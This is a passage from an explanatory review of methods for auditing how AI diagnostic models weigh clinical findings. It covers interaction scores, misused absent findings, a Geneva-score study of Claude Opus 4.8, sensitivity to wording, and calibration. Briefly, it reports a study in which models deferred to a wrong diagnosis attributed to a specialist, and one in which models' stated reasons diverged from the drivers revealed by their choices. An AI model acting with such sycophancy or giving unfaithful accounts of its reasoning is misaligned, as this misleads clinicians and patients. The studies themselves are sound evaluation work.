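In the malaria example, the negative interaction is harmless and arises because the two findings carry the same information. Harmless negative interactions can also arise when either of two findings is enough to make a different diagnosis the closest rival. Suppose asthma is as likely as pneumonia and seven times as likely as heart failure. A normal blood marker of infection and the absence of fever each make pneumonia 20 times less likely. Either finding alone makes heart failure the closest rival and raises asthma's margin from 0 to 1.95, and adding the other doesn't change the margin. The interaction is −1.95, although both findings are sound and the model has used them correctly.

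Fansi Tchango and colleagues drew most of the simulated patients' findings independently of one another, given the disease, age and sex. When only two diseases are compared, the weights of independent findings add up. A perfect reasoner should therefore show an interaction only if the closest rival disease changes, or if one finding depends on another, as the location of a pain depends on there being a pain. Symptoms in real patients come in clusters, though, so a model that is right about real patients could be wrong about the simulated ones.

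The auditors used automatic rules to sort the strong interactions. In the simulated cases, 41.9% of the total strength came from plausible support for the diagnosis and 47.1% from conflict between diagnoses or from findings that partly cancelled out. Another 7.9% came from medical history and 2.2% from suspicious uses of absent findings. The labels are provisional, and the auditors treated none of them as proof of an error.

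Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, used the same interaction formula on legal cases but interpreted cancellation differently. In one case, Andy bites Charlie, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. The words "with a shovel" raised a legal model's score for convicting Andy of assault, although it was Bob who used the shovel. Legal experts and volunteers had decided in advance that such phrases should have no influence. By this standard, more than half of the interactions were unreasonable. Zhang also found that more than 60% of the interaction effects cancelled out, and took this as a sign of ambiguity and noise in the models' judgement.

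Marking phrases in advance works in the shovel example because nothing Bob did can make Andy guilty of assault. A medical finding is harder to exclude in advance because its relevance depends on the diagnosis. A rash has little to do with an inguinal hernia (a bulge of tissue in the groin), may or may not matter in a patient with suspected flu, and is important evidence for lupus.

### What the reviewers judged

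To find out which interactions were clinically sound, the auditors gave 130 of the strongest to five senior medical reviewers. For each interaction, the reviewers saw the diagnosis, the competing diagnoses, the findings, the direction and size of the effect, and a short description of the case. They didn't know which model had produced the interaction or how the automatic rules had labelled it. All five gave the same initial judgement for 77% of the interactions and settled the rest by discussion.

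They judged 111 interactions valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions were among the 20 items that the rules had labelled as possible misuse of absent findings. None of the 40 items labelled as conflict or cancellation was invalid, which supports the auditors' decision not to treat negative interactions as errors.

In several of the invalid items, "no recent travel" combined with other findings to raise the margin for an asthma attack, allergic sinusitis or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The absence of travel could legitimately favour asthma if its closest rival were an infection caught abroad, but the reviewers could see the list of rivals and found no such justification. Travel was also uncommon among the simulated patients, because Fansi Tchango and colleagues had set its probability at 25%. Learning that a patient has not travelled recently provides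 very little evidence for a diagnosis unless a rival disease is linked to travel.

The rest of the invalid items mostly involved skin findings, such as whether a rash was peeling, in patients with a hernia or flu.

*NSIDDx* (2026) reports 26 cases in which diagnostic software of a different design converted symptoms that patients had explicitly denied into standard codes for having them, which then counted as positive evidence. It isn't clear whether the audited models made the same mistake or were reacting to the mention of travel in some other way.

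Ignoring absent findings would also be a mistake. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) removed the findings that doctors had explicitly recorded as normal from difficult hospital cases. The share of cases in which the model's first choice was correct fell by about 2–3% on average. The auditors' rule for spotting misuse could also flag sound reasoning, because it covered any strong positive interaction that included an absent finding. It would have flagged the absence of fever in the asthma example. Of the 20 items that reviewers saw under this label, 9 were not invalid.

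The auditors deliberately filled the sample with strong and suspicious interactions, so the 11 errors out of 130 don't show how often these models misuse evidence. They also don't show that misuse is confined to absent findings. In a separate check of 100 strong interactions that the rules had not flagged as suspicious, reviewers judged 10% invalid.

Some of the apparent misuse depended on how the auditors hid a finding. On 200 simulated cases, they compared deleting hidden findings with marking them as "not specified", which is a fairer test. Marking them instead of deleting them reduced BioMistral's suspicious interactions from 1.38 per case to 0.15, but Qwen's only from 2.38 to 2.17. Deletion therefore caused most of BioMistral's apparent errors but few of Qwen's.

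### What single-finding scores missed

In the simulated cases, single findings accounted for only 18.0% of the strength of the strong interactions, pairs for 27.5%, and triples for 54.4%. Looking at single findings alone would therefore discard most of the strength the auditors measured.

Eight findings form 28 pairs and 56 triples, so triples make up 61% of all possible interactions, slightly more than their share of the strength. This makes the comparison less dramatic than it looks. The average strong effect was largest for single findings, at 2.98, compared with 2.48 for pairs and 2.16 for triples.

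Accidents of wording also affect triples more than single findings, because each triple combines eight margins instead of two. If these accidents shift every margin at random with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 24% of single findings and 56% of triples with no real effect would pass the auditors' threshold of 0.5. The average triple was far above that threshold, so chance can't explain most of the strong triples, but it could explain many of the weaker ones.

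Research outside medicine also supports testing combinations. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler (2025) found that a method that includes interactions between inputs reproduced language models' outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

The evidence is more mixed on whether testing combinations also reveals the words that people consider important. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a patient with signs of a stroke, to whom a model assigned a 98.7% probability of needing immediate care. Methods that score many combinations of words ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first. But on a set of questions about pairs of sentences, removing one word at a time agreed slightly better with the words people chose. About 59% of its top-ranked words matched theirs, compared with 57% for an estimate of the Shapley value.

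The auditors found that testing single findings would have revealed none of the 11 invalid interactions, and testing pairs would have revealed four. They note that this comparison favours the search that included triples, because all 11 came from that search. A search of single findings might have turned up other errors that the reviewers never saw. The single-finding score also adds a finding while the other selected findings are hidden, whereas Ahmed's method removes a finding from the full text, so the result doesn't show what Ahmed's method would have missed.

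### Removing the suspicious findings

An invalid interaction doesn't necessarily affect the diagnosis. To check, the auditors edited the suspicious findings in 86 simulated cases and asked all five models again. The table covers only cases that the model had diagnosed correctly before the edit. A strong change is a shift of at least 0.5 in the log probability of the diagnosis, a shift of at least 1 in its margin, or any change in its rank.

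| Finding edited | Cases | Strong change | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent travel, large earlier effect | 11 | 11.6% | 0.7% |
| No recent travel, small earlier effect | 20 | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Skin findings in hernia, large earlier effect | 14 | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Skin findings, small earlier effect | 5 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Skin findings that are clinically relevant | 24 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

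Editing "no recent travel" almost never changed the rank of the correct diagnosis, even though some of the clearest errors the reviewers found involved this finding. The skin findings had the most effect where doctors would want them to. For hernia, they caused strong changes hardly more often than in the comparison cases in which they had shown little effect, although there were only five such comparison cases.

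These percentages combine results from different kinds of edit. For travel, the auditors deleted the statement, marked it as unknown, or reversed it to say that the patient had travelled. A reversal should have a larger effect than a deletion if the rival diagnoses include an infection caught abroad, so separate figures would be easier to interpret.

The hernia cases also show how a suspicious interaction can mislead. Skin findings reinforced abdominal pain's support for a hernia, which makes no clinical sense. Yet in the auditors' example, removing them increased the margin for hernia and left its rank unchanged. Both results can occur together if, for example, a rash lowers the margin by 1.5 on its own but adds 1.0 in combination with the pain, since removing it then raises the margin by 0.5. In 44.3% of the edits to these hernia cases, the score of the strongest rival diagnosis fell. The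 skin findings had apparently been supporting skin diseases and allergies more than they supported a hernia.

A different problem appeared with myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. Removing the finding that the patient had a family history of the disease sharply lowered the margin, and in one example another diagnosis took first place. Family history is a legitimate reason to suspect myasthenia gravis, but this finding also contains the name of the correct answer. The model may have been responding to the inherited risk, matching the name to an option on the list, or both. Describing the relative's illness without naming it would help to separate the two explanations.

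### Judging a finding by its role

The score for the family history was large and the score for the travel history was small, but the scores alone are not enough to judge whether the model used these findings properly. Someone also has to decide how each finding should affect confidence in a particular diagnosis, given the competing diagnoses. The auditors distinguished findings that support the diagnosis, support a competing one, count against the diagnosis, change its starting probability, or have no clear connection with it. Deciding this before seeing the scores makes it harder to invent a justification for a surprising result.

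The rival diagnoses matter because a finding can fit a disease without distinguishing it from them, as the frothy secretions did in the man with fluid in his lungs. *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio* cites research showing that the most common error in diagnostic reasoning among medical students and inexperienced doctors is to support a diagnosis with findings that don't distinguish it from its rivals.

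In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice the findings that distinguish one diagnosis from another. They took 5,383 simulated cases from DDXPlus and replaced the findings that separated the correct diagnosis from its main rival with findings that pointed to the rival. Physicians approved 96% of the 1,500 pairs of original and edited cases they checked. GPT-5 solved 54% of the original cases, but gave the same diagnosis after the edit in 52% of those. Med42, one of the audited models, solved only 6.5% of the original cases and kept the old diagnosis in 44% of those.

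These rates count only final answers, but Chen and colleagues also sorted the errors of reasoning models by type. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the model ignored the key findings. In others it acknowledged them but analysed them too little, or argued for its first diagnosis anyway. The margin between the two diagnoses would measure how far the model's preference moved towards the rival, which neither the rates nor the error types do. A fall from 4 to 0.5 would mean that the new evidence had an effect but was given too little weight, while a margin that stayed at 4 would mean that it had no effect.

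## The revised Geneva score: the same patients described in two ways

For a few conditions, a published scoring rule gives each finding a fixed number of points. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, compared a language model with one such rule, which estimates the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The model reproduced every point value correctly, but its classifications of patients often differed from the rule's and changed a great deal when the researchers described the same patients differently.

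### A rule with 384 possible patients

Doctors use the Geneva score to judge how likely a suspected embolism is before ordering a scan. *A comprehensive review of venous thromboembolism risk assessment models* (2026) traces the first version to 2001, when a Swiss team derived it from 1,090 emergency patients. That version required blood-gas measurements and a chest X-ray. The 2006 revision needs only the patient's history and a physical examination.

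| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 3 |
| Surgery or a leg fracture in the past month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Heart rate 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Heart rate 95 or more | 5 |
| Pain on pressing the deep leg veins, with swelling of one leg | 4 |

A total of 0 to 3 points means low risk, 4 to 10 intermediate and 11 or more high. A 72-year-old woman with a heart rate of 104 and a previous clot scores 9, which is intermediate risk. If she is also coughing up blood, she scores 11, which is high risk.

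Seven yes-or-no findings and three heart-rate bands make 2⁷ × 3 = 384 possible patients, few enough to test every one. The score puts 11 at low risk, 156 at intermediate and 217 at high. Real patients are distributed very differently. Among 100 patients with suspected embolism in *Brief cardiovascular imaging with pocket-size ultrasound devices* (2018), 54 were at low risk, 44 at intermediate and 2 at high. A model's rate of agreement with the score across all 384 possible patients therefore doesn't estimate how often the two would agree in a clinic.

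### Exact weights, inconsistent classifications

Heston and Hwang tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 between June and August 2026. They listed the score's nine components without naming the score and asked for a numerical weight for each. They did this ten times, then ten more times with the components described in lay terms and listed in a different order. The model gave the exact published points in all 20 trials.

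They then asked it to classify each patient's risk in one word, again without naming the score. They used two wordings that contained the same information. One stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and stated that anything unlisted was absent. The researchers ran each wording twice on all 384 patients.

| Result | Present and absent findings listed | Only present findings listed |
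|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the score (average of two runs) | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients classified as low risk (average of two runs) | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Patients whose category changed between identical runs | 26.6% | 22.9% |
| Comparisons in which added risk lowered the category (range of two runs) | 2.5–3.0% | 2.3–3.3% |

When the model's category differed from the score's, it was nearly always lower. The model classified about 160 patients as low risk under the longer wording and 55 under the shorter one. Random variation between runs should move patients in both directions, but the longer wording produced a net shift of more than a quarter of all patients into the low-risk category.

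The model often ignored the one-word instruction and wrote out a calculation, which in some answers shows where it went wrong. These calculations named a Geneva score about 91% of the time under both wordings. But the stated total was correct in only 104 of 197 checkable answers under the longer wording, compared with 89 of 97 under the shorter one. This suggests that the model usually picked the right rule but miscalculated the total more often when the absent findings were listed. This evidence covers a minority of answers, because the other 1,242 contained no total that the researchers could check.

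Heston and Hwang consider the listed absences the most likely cause, which would fit the audited models' misuse of absent findings. They didn't separate this from the effect of a longer prompt, and they wrote the shorter wording only after seeing the first results, so they call the comparison exploratory. Another result complicates this explanation, because among patients with identical scores, those with more absent findings tended to get the lower category even when the prompt didn't list the absences. In one run with the shorter wording, this happened in 1,074 pairs of patients and the reverse in 459. Patients who reach the same score with more absent findings have fewer findings present, but these are worth more points on average, so the model may have been partly counting findings instead of adding up their points.

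### What a category can hide

These results can't show how much negating a finding lowered the model's probability, because the model answered with categories. A finding also often changes the score without changing the category. Coughing up blood adds two points, which changes the category only if the patient's other findings total 2, 3, 9 or 10. Of the 192 possible combinations of other findings, 44 have one of those totals. A model that applied the score perfectly would change its answer in 23% of these combinations when a researcher negated this finding. Claude changed its answer for 23% to 27% of patients when the researchers changed nothing. With one answer per version, an effect of this size would be hard to distinguish from chance.

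The shorter wording includes a statement that any unlisted finding is absent, so deleting a finding from the list amounts to saying that the patient doesn't have it.

These patients are imaginary, and the score is only an imperfect guide to their risk. In the study of 100 real patients, scans confirmed an embolism in 9 of the 54 at low risk and 13 of the 44 at intermediate risk. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Geneva clinical scale* (2025) applied original and simplified versions of the score to 1,237 Colombian patients and found both barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.506 and 0.546. A model that disagrees with the score may therefore sometimes be more accurate. But if it puts the same patient in two different risk categories, at least one of its answers is wrong, however accurate the score is.

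### Adding a risk factor should not lower the risk

Heston and Hwang also checked the answers for *monotonicity*. Every finding in the score adds points, so if one patient has all of another's findings plus either at least one more or a higher heart rate, that patient should never get a lower category. The 384 patients form 12,738 such pairs, and the model broke the rule in 2.3% to 3.3% of them.

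No set of positive weights can explain these reversals, although chance can explain some of them, given how often the category changed between identical runs. The low rate may also make the model look better than it is, because most of the pairs differ by several findings, which makes a reversal less likely. Only 1,344 pairs, or 11%, differ by a single yes-or-no finding at the same heart rate, which is the comparison that matters for scoring one finding. The researchers don't report a separate rate for those pairs.

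Monotonicity tests, like the directional checks on intensive-care notes described earlier, require agreement about which way a finding should move the risk, but no patient outcomes. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes 12 such tests for intensive-care predictions, each based on a clinical guideline. For instance, the predicted risk of death shouldn't fall when a patient's organ-failure score worsens. In a pilot with heart-disease data, three conventional prediction models had AUROCs of 0.849 to 0.900 but violated five rules at rates of 27% to 87%. The tests detect effects in the wrong direction but not effects of the wrong size, so a model that gave coughing up blood ten times its proper weight would pass.

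### How far wording moves a probability

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, measured the effect of wording on probabilities instead of categories. They used a language model to reword 200 medical questions in ten ways each, and kept 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings after automatic checks and a clinician's review. They read the probabilities that 16 small open models assigned to the option letters. This method involves no random sampling, so the differences in probability came from the wording.

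The models' confidence changed by 4 to 9 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the set of questions. The chosen answer changed for 7% to 17% of the rewordings. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones tended to have the largest effect, while expanding abbreviations had a smaller effect.

Even these figures may understate how much the probability of a given diagnosis changes. Like the Counterfactual Probability Gap, they compare the probability of the model's top answer under each description, so the difference can be zero even when the top answer changes.

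Larger models may be steadier, at least for some decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between two reasonable recommendations in 50 ethical dilemmas, ten times each. The typical model made the same choice at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. In three leading models, paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of choices, which the team couldn't distinguish from the 3% that changed when the same wording was repeated. The models did change their choices when the substance of a case changed. However, a model that makes the same choice each time may still give different probabilities.

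The order of the evidence can matter too. When *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* shuffled the earlier evidence in diagnostic cases, 29% to 53% of final outcomes changed, partly because some models gave a diagnosis before seeing everything. In pairs where the model had received the same evidence by a fixed point, all but one of the models gave similar probabilities at that point, but their final diagnoses still differed in 6% to 21% of pairs. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) reversed the order of the facts in 100 cases, and a diagnostic score fell from 70.3 to 44.3. That score is the area under a curve, so part of the fall may reflect useful facts arriving later.

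A patient's writing style can also affect the answer. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) found that even extra spaces and typing errors changed the advice that four older models gave about managing a condition at home. In *Green Shielding* (2026), Li, Sanchez and colleagues rewrote patients' messages as neutral clinical descriptions. The models then listed fewer diagnoses, and a larger share of them were plausible, but the models missed more of the likely and the dangerous ones. Tidying up a patient's message before removing a finding may therefore itself change which diagnoses the model considers.

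The wording of a question can also favour an answer. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, found that positive and negative phrasings of a question could lead models to different conclusions from the same trial evidence. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, added a wrong diagnosis to 200 cases and attributed it to a specialist. Across five models, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.5%, while average stated confidence fell only from 89.6% to 76.7%. The same wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy less when the prompt described the finding only as "thought to be associated with" it.

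A sensible doctor would give a specialist's opinion some weight, but the opinion can still spoil a removal experiment. If a record says that a specialist suspects an embolism, removing the patient's leg pain from the record may change the model's confidence little, because the opinion already reflects that finding.

### How many times to ask

The researcher can at least reduce chance variation by repeating the question and averaging the answers. Suppose a model's stated probability for the same prompt varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the answers are independent, the difference between one answer for the full case and one for the edited case has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. With n answers for each version, the standard error of the average drop is 7.1/√n. Reducing it to 2 points requires 13 answers per version, a total of 26 for one finding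 in one patient.

*Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (2026) recommends repeating high-risk prompts at least three to five times. Three to five repeats could reveal an unstable answer, but in this example they would leave a standard error of 3 to 4 points. Counting how often the model names the disease would require about 1,250 answers per version to reduce the standard error to 2 points, if the true frequency is near 50%.

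Setting a model to be deterministic doesn't always remove the variation. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites research that traces part of the remaining variation to rounding, which can differ with the number of requests a computer processes together. Heston and Hwang couldn't adjust the randomness of Claude Opus 4.8 because Anthropic had withdrawn that setting for the model.

Repeating one prompt also doesn't reduce or reveal the effect of its wording. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (2026), a study outside medicine, scores from odd- and even-numbered repeats had a correlation of 0.98, while scores from different wordings had an average correlation of only 0.53.

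*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a variance formula for coding tests that separates variation between problems from variation between runs. The same reasoning applies to wordings. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true probability drop across wordings, and σ the standard deviation of a single answer. With K wordings and R answers per version of each,

variance of the average drop = (τ² + 2σ²/R) / K

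More repeats shrink only the second term, while more wordings shrink both. The table assumes that τ is 4 points and σ is 5.

| Wordings | Answers per version of each wording | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 26 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 4.1 points |
| 13 | 1 | 26 | 2.3 points |
| 17 | 1 | 34 | 2.0 points |

For the same total of 26 answers, using 13 wordings once each roughly halves the error. But a researcher who cares about only one format, such as a hospital's standard form, can just repeat that prompt, because variation across other wordings is irrelevant.

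### Separating the finding from the edit

A better experiment would deliberately vary the wording and include a harmless comparison edit, as suggested earlier for the Counterfactual Probability Gap. For coughing up blood, it could work as follows.

1. Write several paraphrases of the full case, including one irrelevant detail, such as the patient's eye colour. Have a clinician confirm that the paraphrases mean the same thing.
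2. Shuffle the order of the findings between paraphrases, but keep it fixed within each one.
3. Make two edited versions of each paraphrase, one without the coughing and one without the eye colour.
4. Ask for the probability of embolism in a new conversation each time, so that the model can't anchor on an earlier estimate.
5. Subtract the change caused by the harmless edit from the change caused by removing the finding.

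If L is the log-odds of embolism, the score for one paraphrase is

[L(full) − L(no coughing)] − [L(full) − L(no eye colour)] = L(no eye colour) − L(no coughing)

The full case cancels out, but asking the model about it still shows how much the harmless edit changed the answer. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases gives the finding's weight, and their spread gives a standard error that accounts for variation from both wording and chance.

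The clinician's check matters because automatic similarity measures can miss a reversal of meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. The harmless detail also needs to be chosen carefully, since drinking coffee, for example, could be relevant to a patient's fast heartbeat.

The scores for harmless edits should keep their signs, because random rises and falls don't cancel out when only absolute changes are recorded. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, added up to 50 irrelevant details, such as eye colour and a liking for chocolate, to the profiles of 50 invented patients. They asked four models for a risk of hospitalisation, five times per version, and measured the absolute change in the average. The first five details produced the largest single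 change, but some of it could be noise. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 5 points, two averages of five answers would typically differ by about 2.5 points even if the details had no effect. The further increase as they added more details is better evidence of an effect, and it was clearest in GPT-4o mini, which showed it under all four prompt styles.

### Stated weights and revealed weights

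Asking the model which findings mattered would take much less work, but its answer may not match how it decides. Claude recited the Geneva points perfectly but often failed to apply them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' explanations of their decisions with the priorities inferred from their choices. They had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most.

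To infer the weights behind the choices, they fitted a simple equation to each model's decisions on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + Σ (weight of attribute × A's advantage on that attribute)

The revealed driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. The equation predicted 80% of the choices on 100 new problems, so the models were using the attributes fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named matched the revealed driver only 61% of the time.

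The stated and revealed drivers disagreed in 42% of cases when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, compared with 11% when one attribute was clearly ahead. Freedman and Toni tested which driver better predicted what would change the decision by removing one attribute at a time in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the revealed driver changed the choice in 59% of these cases, and removing the stated driver changed it in 36%. The stated reasons were still not arbitrary, since models almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

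When Panda and colleagues asked models to itemise a patient's risk, some of the stated weights were stranger. One answer added 0.5 for having a driving licence, as a "potential barrier to accessing care", and another subtracted 0.1 for picking up litter. The team could not confirm that these items had influenced the total. Removing each item and asking again would test this directly.

Heston and Hwang don't report the weights implied by Claude's classifications, but they published the raw answers. Fitting a similar equation to the answers for the 384 patients, separately for each wording, would show how many points each finding was worth in practice. It could also show whether listing the absent findings lowered every weight or only some.

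## Whether the model's probabilities match what happens to patients

A model can weigh findings consistently and still give probabilities that bear little relation to how often patients have the disease. Gao and colleagues tested this with the hospital records of 660 patients. Physicians who reviewed the charts found sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%. Two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, read each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results as text. For each disease, the researchers asked the models a yes-or-no question and recorded the token probability of "yes". They also asked the models to state the probability of disease as a percentage.

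The token probabilities for all patients lay between 0.323 and 0.337. If edited records also stayed within that range, removing a finding could have changed the probability by at most 1.4 percentage points, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most 1.07. The models also ranked patients no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated percentages.

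### Two measures of error

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average confidence − observed frequency|

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. It doesn't use bins. Lower is better for both measures.

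Suppose a model gives ten patients a 90% probability of a disease and seven of them have it. It gives another ten patients 30%, and three have it. The predicted and actual rates differ by 20 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.10. In the first group, each patient with the disease adds 0.01 to the Brier total and each patient without it adds 0.81. The Brier score is the average over all 20 patients, which is 0.23.

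A model can be well calibrated without using the evidence at all. Half of these patients have the disease, so a model that answered 50% for everyone would have a perfect ECE of zero, though its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.25. Its answer would stay the same whatever a researcher removed from the record, so every finding would have a weight of zero.

A model can also be well calibrated while using only some of the findings. In the pooled studies of giant cell arteritis, a model that gave a probability of 68% for patients with jaw pain and 23% for everyone else would be well calibrated, even though neither headache nor any blood test affected its probabilities.

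A model can have a low ECE without being able to tell which patients have a disease. In the hospital study, Llama's stated percentages for heart failure had an ECE of 0.77, so it must have given most patients a very high probability of a disease that only 11% of them had. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the text, the ECE fell to 0.01. The AUROC for stated percentages was close to chance overall, so most likely the model's typical answer moved near 11% without the model having learned to recognise heart failure. Mistral's ECEs for token probabilities also mainly reflect how common each disease was. They were 0.07 for sepsis, 0.18 for abnormal rhythm and 0.21 for heart failure, while a constant answer of 33% would have ECEs of about 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22.

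Models other than those two also give constant answers. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Conventional models can also do little better than a constant answer. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports an average Brier score of 0.0838 for predicting 18 causes of respiratory infection. Using how common each cause was as its predicted probability for every patient would have scored 0.0847.

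### Examination questions and real patients

Newer models are much better calibrated on examination questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, six models answered 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and rated their confidence in each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063, while GPT-4o had the highest, 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. The specialty affected calibration more than the choice between most of these models did. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

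Some later models have similar results, but others do not. On the general questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ECE was 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. ECE and the Brier score can also rank models differently. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compares Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth. Their Brier scores for the leading diagnosis were nearly equal, at 0.104 and 0.109, but Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083. This can happen when one model's confidence is further from the observed frequencies but better separates right answers from wrong ones.

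A patient's probability of disease depends on how common the disease is where the patient is treated. Examination questions don't test this, because each has one right answer among four or five, however rare the disease is. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested MedJev, a small open model that returns a probability for each option without writing text. Its ECE was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of examination and case questions. When it predicted which hospital patients would die before discharge, it ranked them very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its ECE was 0.286. The team attributes this error to the model not accounting for the local death rate. Good calibration on examination questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities will match outcomes at a particular hospital.

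### What miscalibration does to a finding's score

Many calibration errors approximately follow a straight line in log-odds:

model's log-odds = a + b × true log-odds

Here a shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount and b stretches or compresses them. When the researcher subtracts the log-odds for the edited case from those for the full case, a cancels and b remains:

measured log-odds change = b × true log-odds change

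The table shows the effect on a finding with a true likelihood ratio of 10 in a patient whose probability is 50% without it.

| Model's error | Without the finding | With the finding | Probability drop | Apparent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 90.9% | 40.9 points | 10 |
| Log-odds doubled | 50.0% | 99.0% | 49.0 points | 100 |
| Log-odds halved | 50.0% | 76.0% | 26.0 points | 3.2 |
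| Log-odds raised by 2 | 88.1% | 98.7% | 10.6 points | 10 |

Doubling the log-odds changes the probability drop by only 8 points but turns a likelihood ratio of 10 into one of 100. Adding 2 to all the log-odds leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged but cuts the drop to about a quarter of its true size. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on which kind of error the model makes.

Researchers can estimate both by fitting a line in the other direction, from the model's log-odds to the observed outcomes. The line's *calibration intercept* should be 0 and its *calibration slope* should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

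*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) reports very different calibration errors for one appendicitis system in two groups of children. In the first group, the intercept was −2.94 and the slope was 1.11, so a prediction of 90% corresponded to an observed rate of less than 40%, but changes in log-odds would have been nearly the right size. In the second group, the intercept was −0.06 and the slope was 0.51. Predictions near 50% were about right, but changes in log-odds were about twice as large as they should have been, so an apparent likelihood ratio of 10 would really have been about 3.

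Models also commonly compress their probabilities into a narrow range. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, weaker models used a narrower range than stronger ones. If the stronger models' wider range is closer to the truth, the weaker models will make every finding look less important than it is.

### Missing and conflicting evidence

A removal experiment depends on how a model's confidence changes when the evidence changes. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested this with 45 invented patients whose memory problems could come from Alzheimer-type decline or from depression. The evidence favoured one condition strongly or moderately, or was evenly balanced. Some descriptions were clear, some included conflicting clues, and others left out important information. Nazzal presented each description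 with three wordings of the question, for a total of 135 trials. The main model was the small GPT-4.1 nano.

The model's stated confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about 5 points when important information was missing. Conflicting clues had no detectable effect on confidence, which Nazzal treats as a failure. But the comparison adjusted for the overall balance of the evidence, and an ideal reasoner who adds up weights of evidence should be equally confident about two patients with the same balance, even if one record contains more contradictions.

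The model made a clearer error in weighing the evidence. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression, it chose the right diagnosis in only 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. It seems to have given the signs of depression too much weight, though the nine trials involved only three patients.

The measured effect of evidence also depended heavily on whether it was read from the model's choices or from its stated confidence. Each extra point on Nazzal's evidence scale roughly doubled the odds that the model would choose Alzheimer-type decline, but raised its stated confidence by only about 1.1 percentage points. Near the average confidence of 78%, that multiplies the odds by only 1.07. Choices are bound to respond more sharply, because a model that only slightly favours one diagnosis still has to pick it. But when stated confidence changes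 so little, most findings will look unimportant. A more capable model can be underconfident too, since GPT-5.5 diagnosed every clear-cut case correctly with an average confidence of only 79%.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) made a more drastic change to 500 medical examination questions, replacing the correct answer with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.040 to 0.600. GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" 38% of the time, but its confidence fell by less than 5 percentage points.

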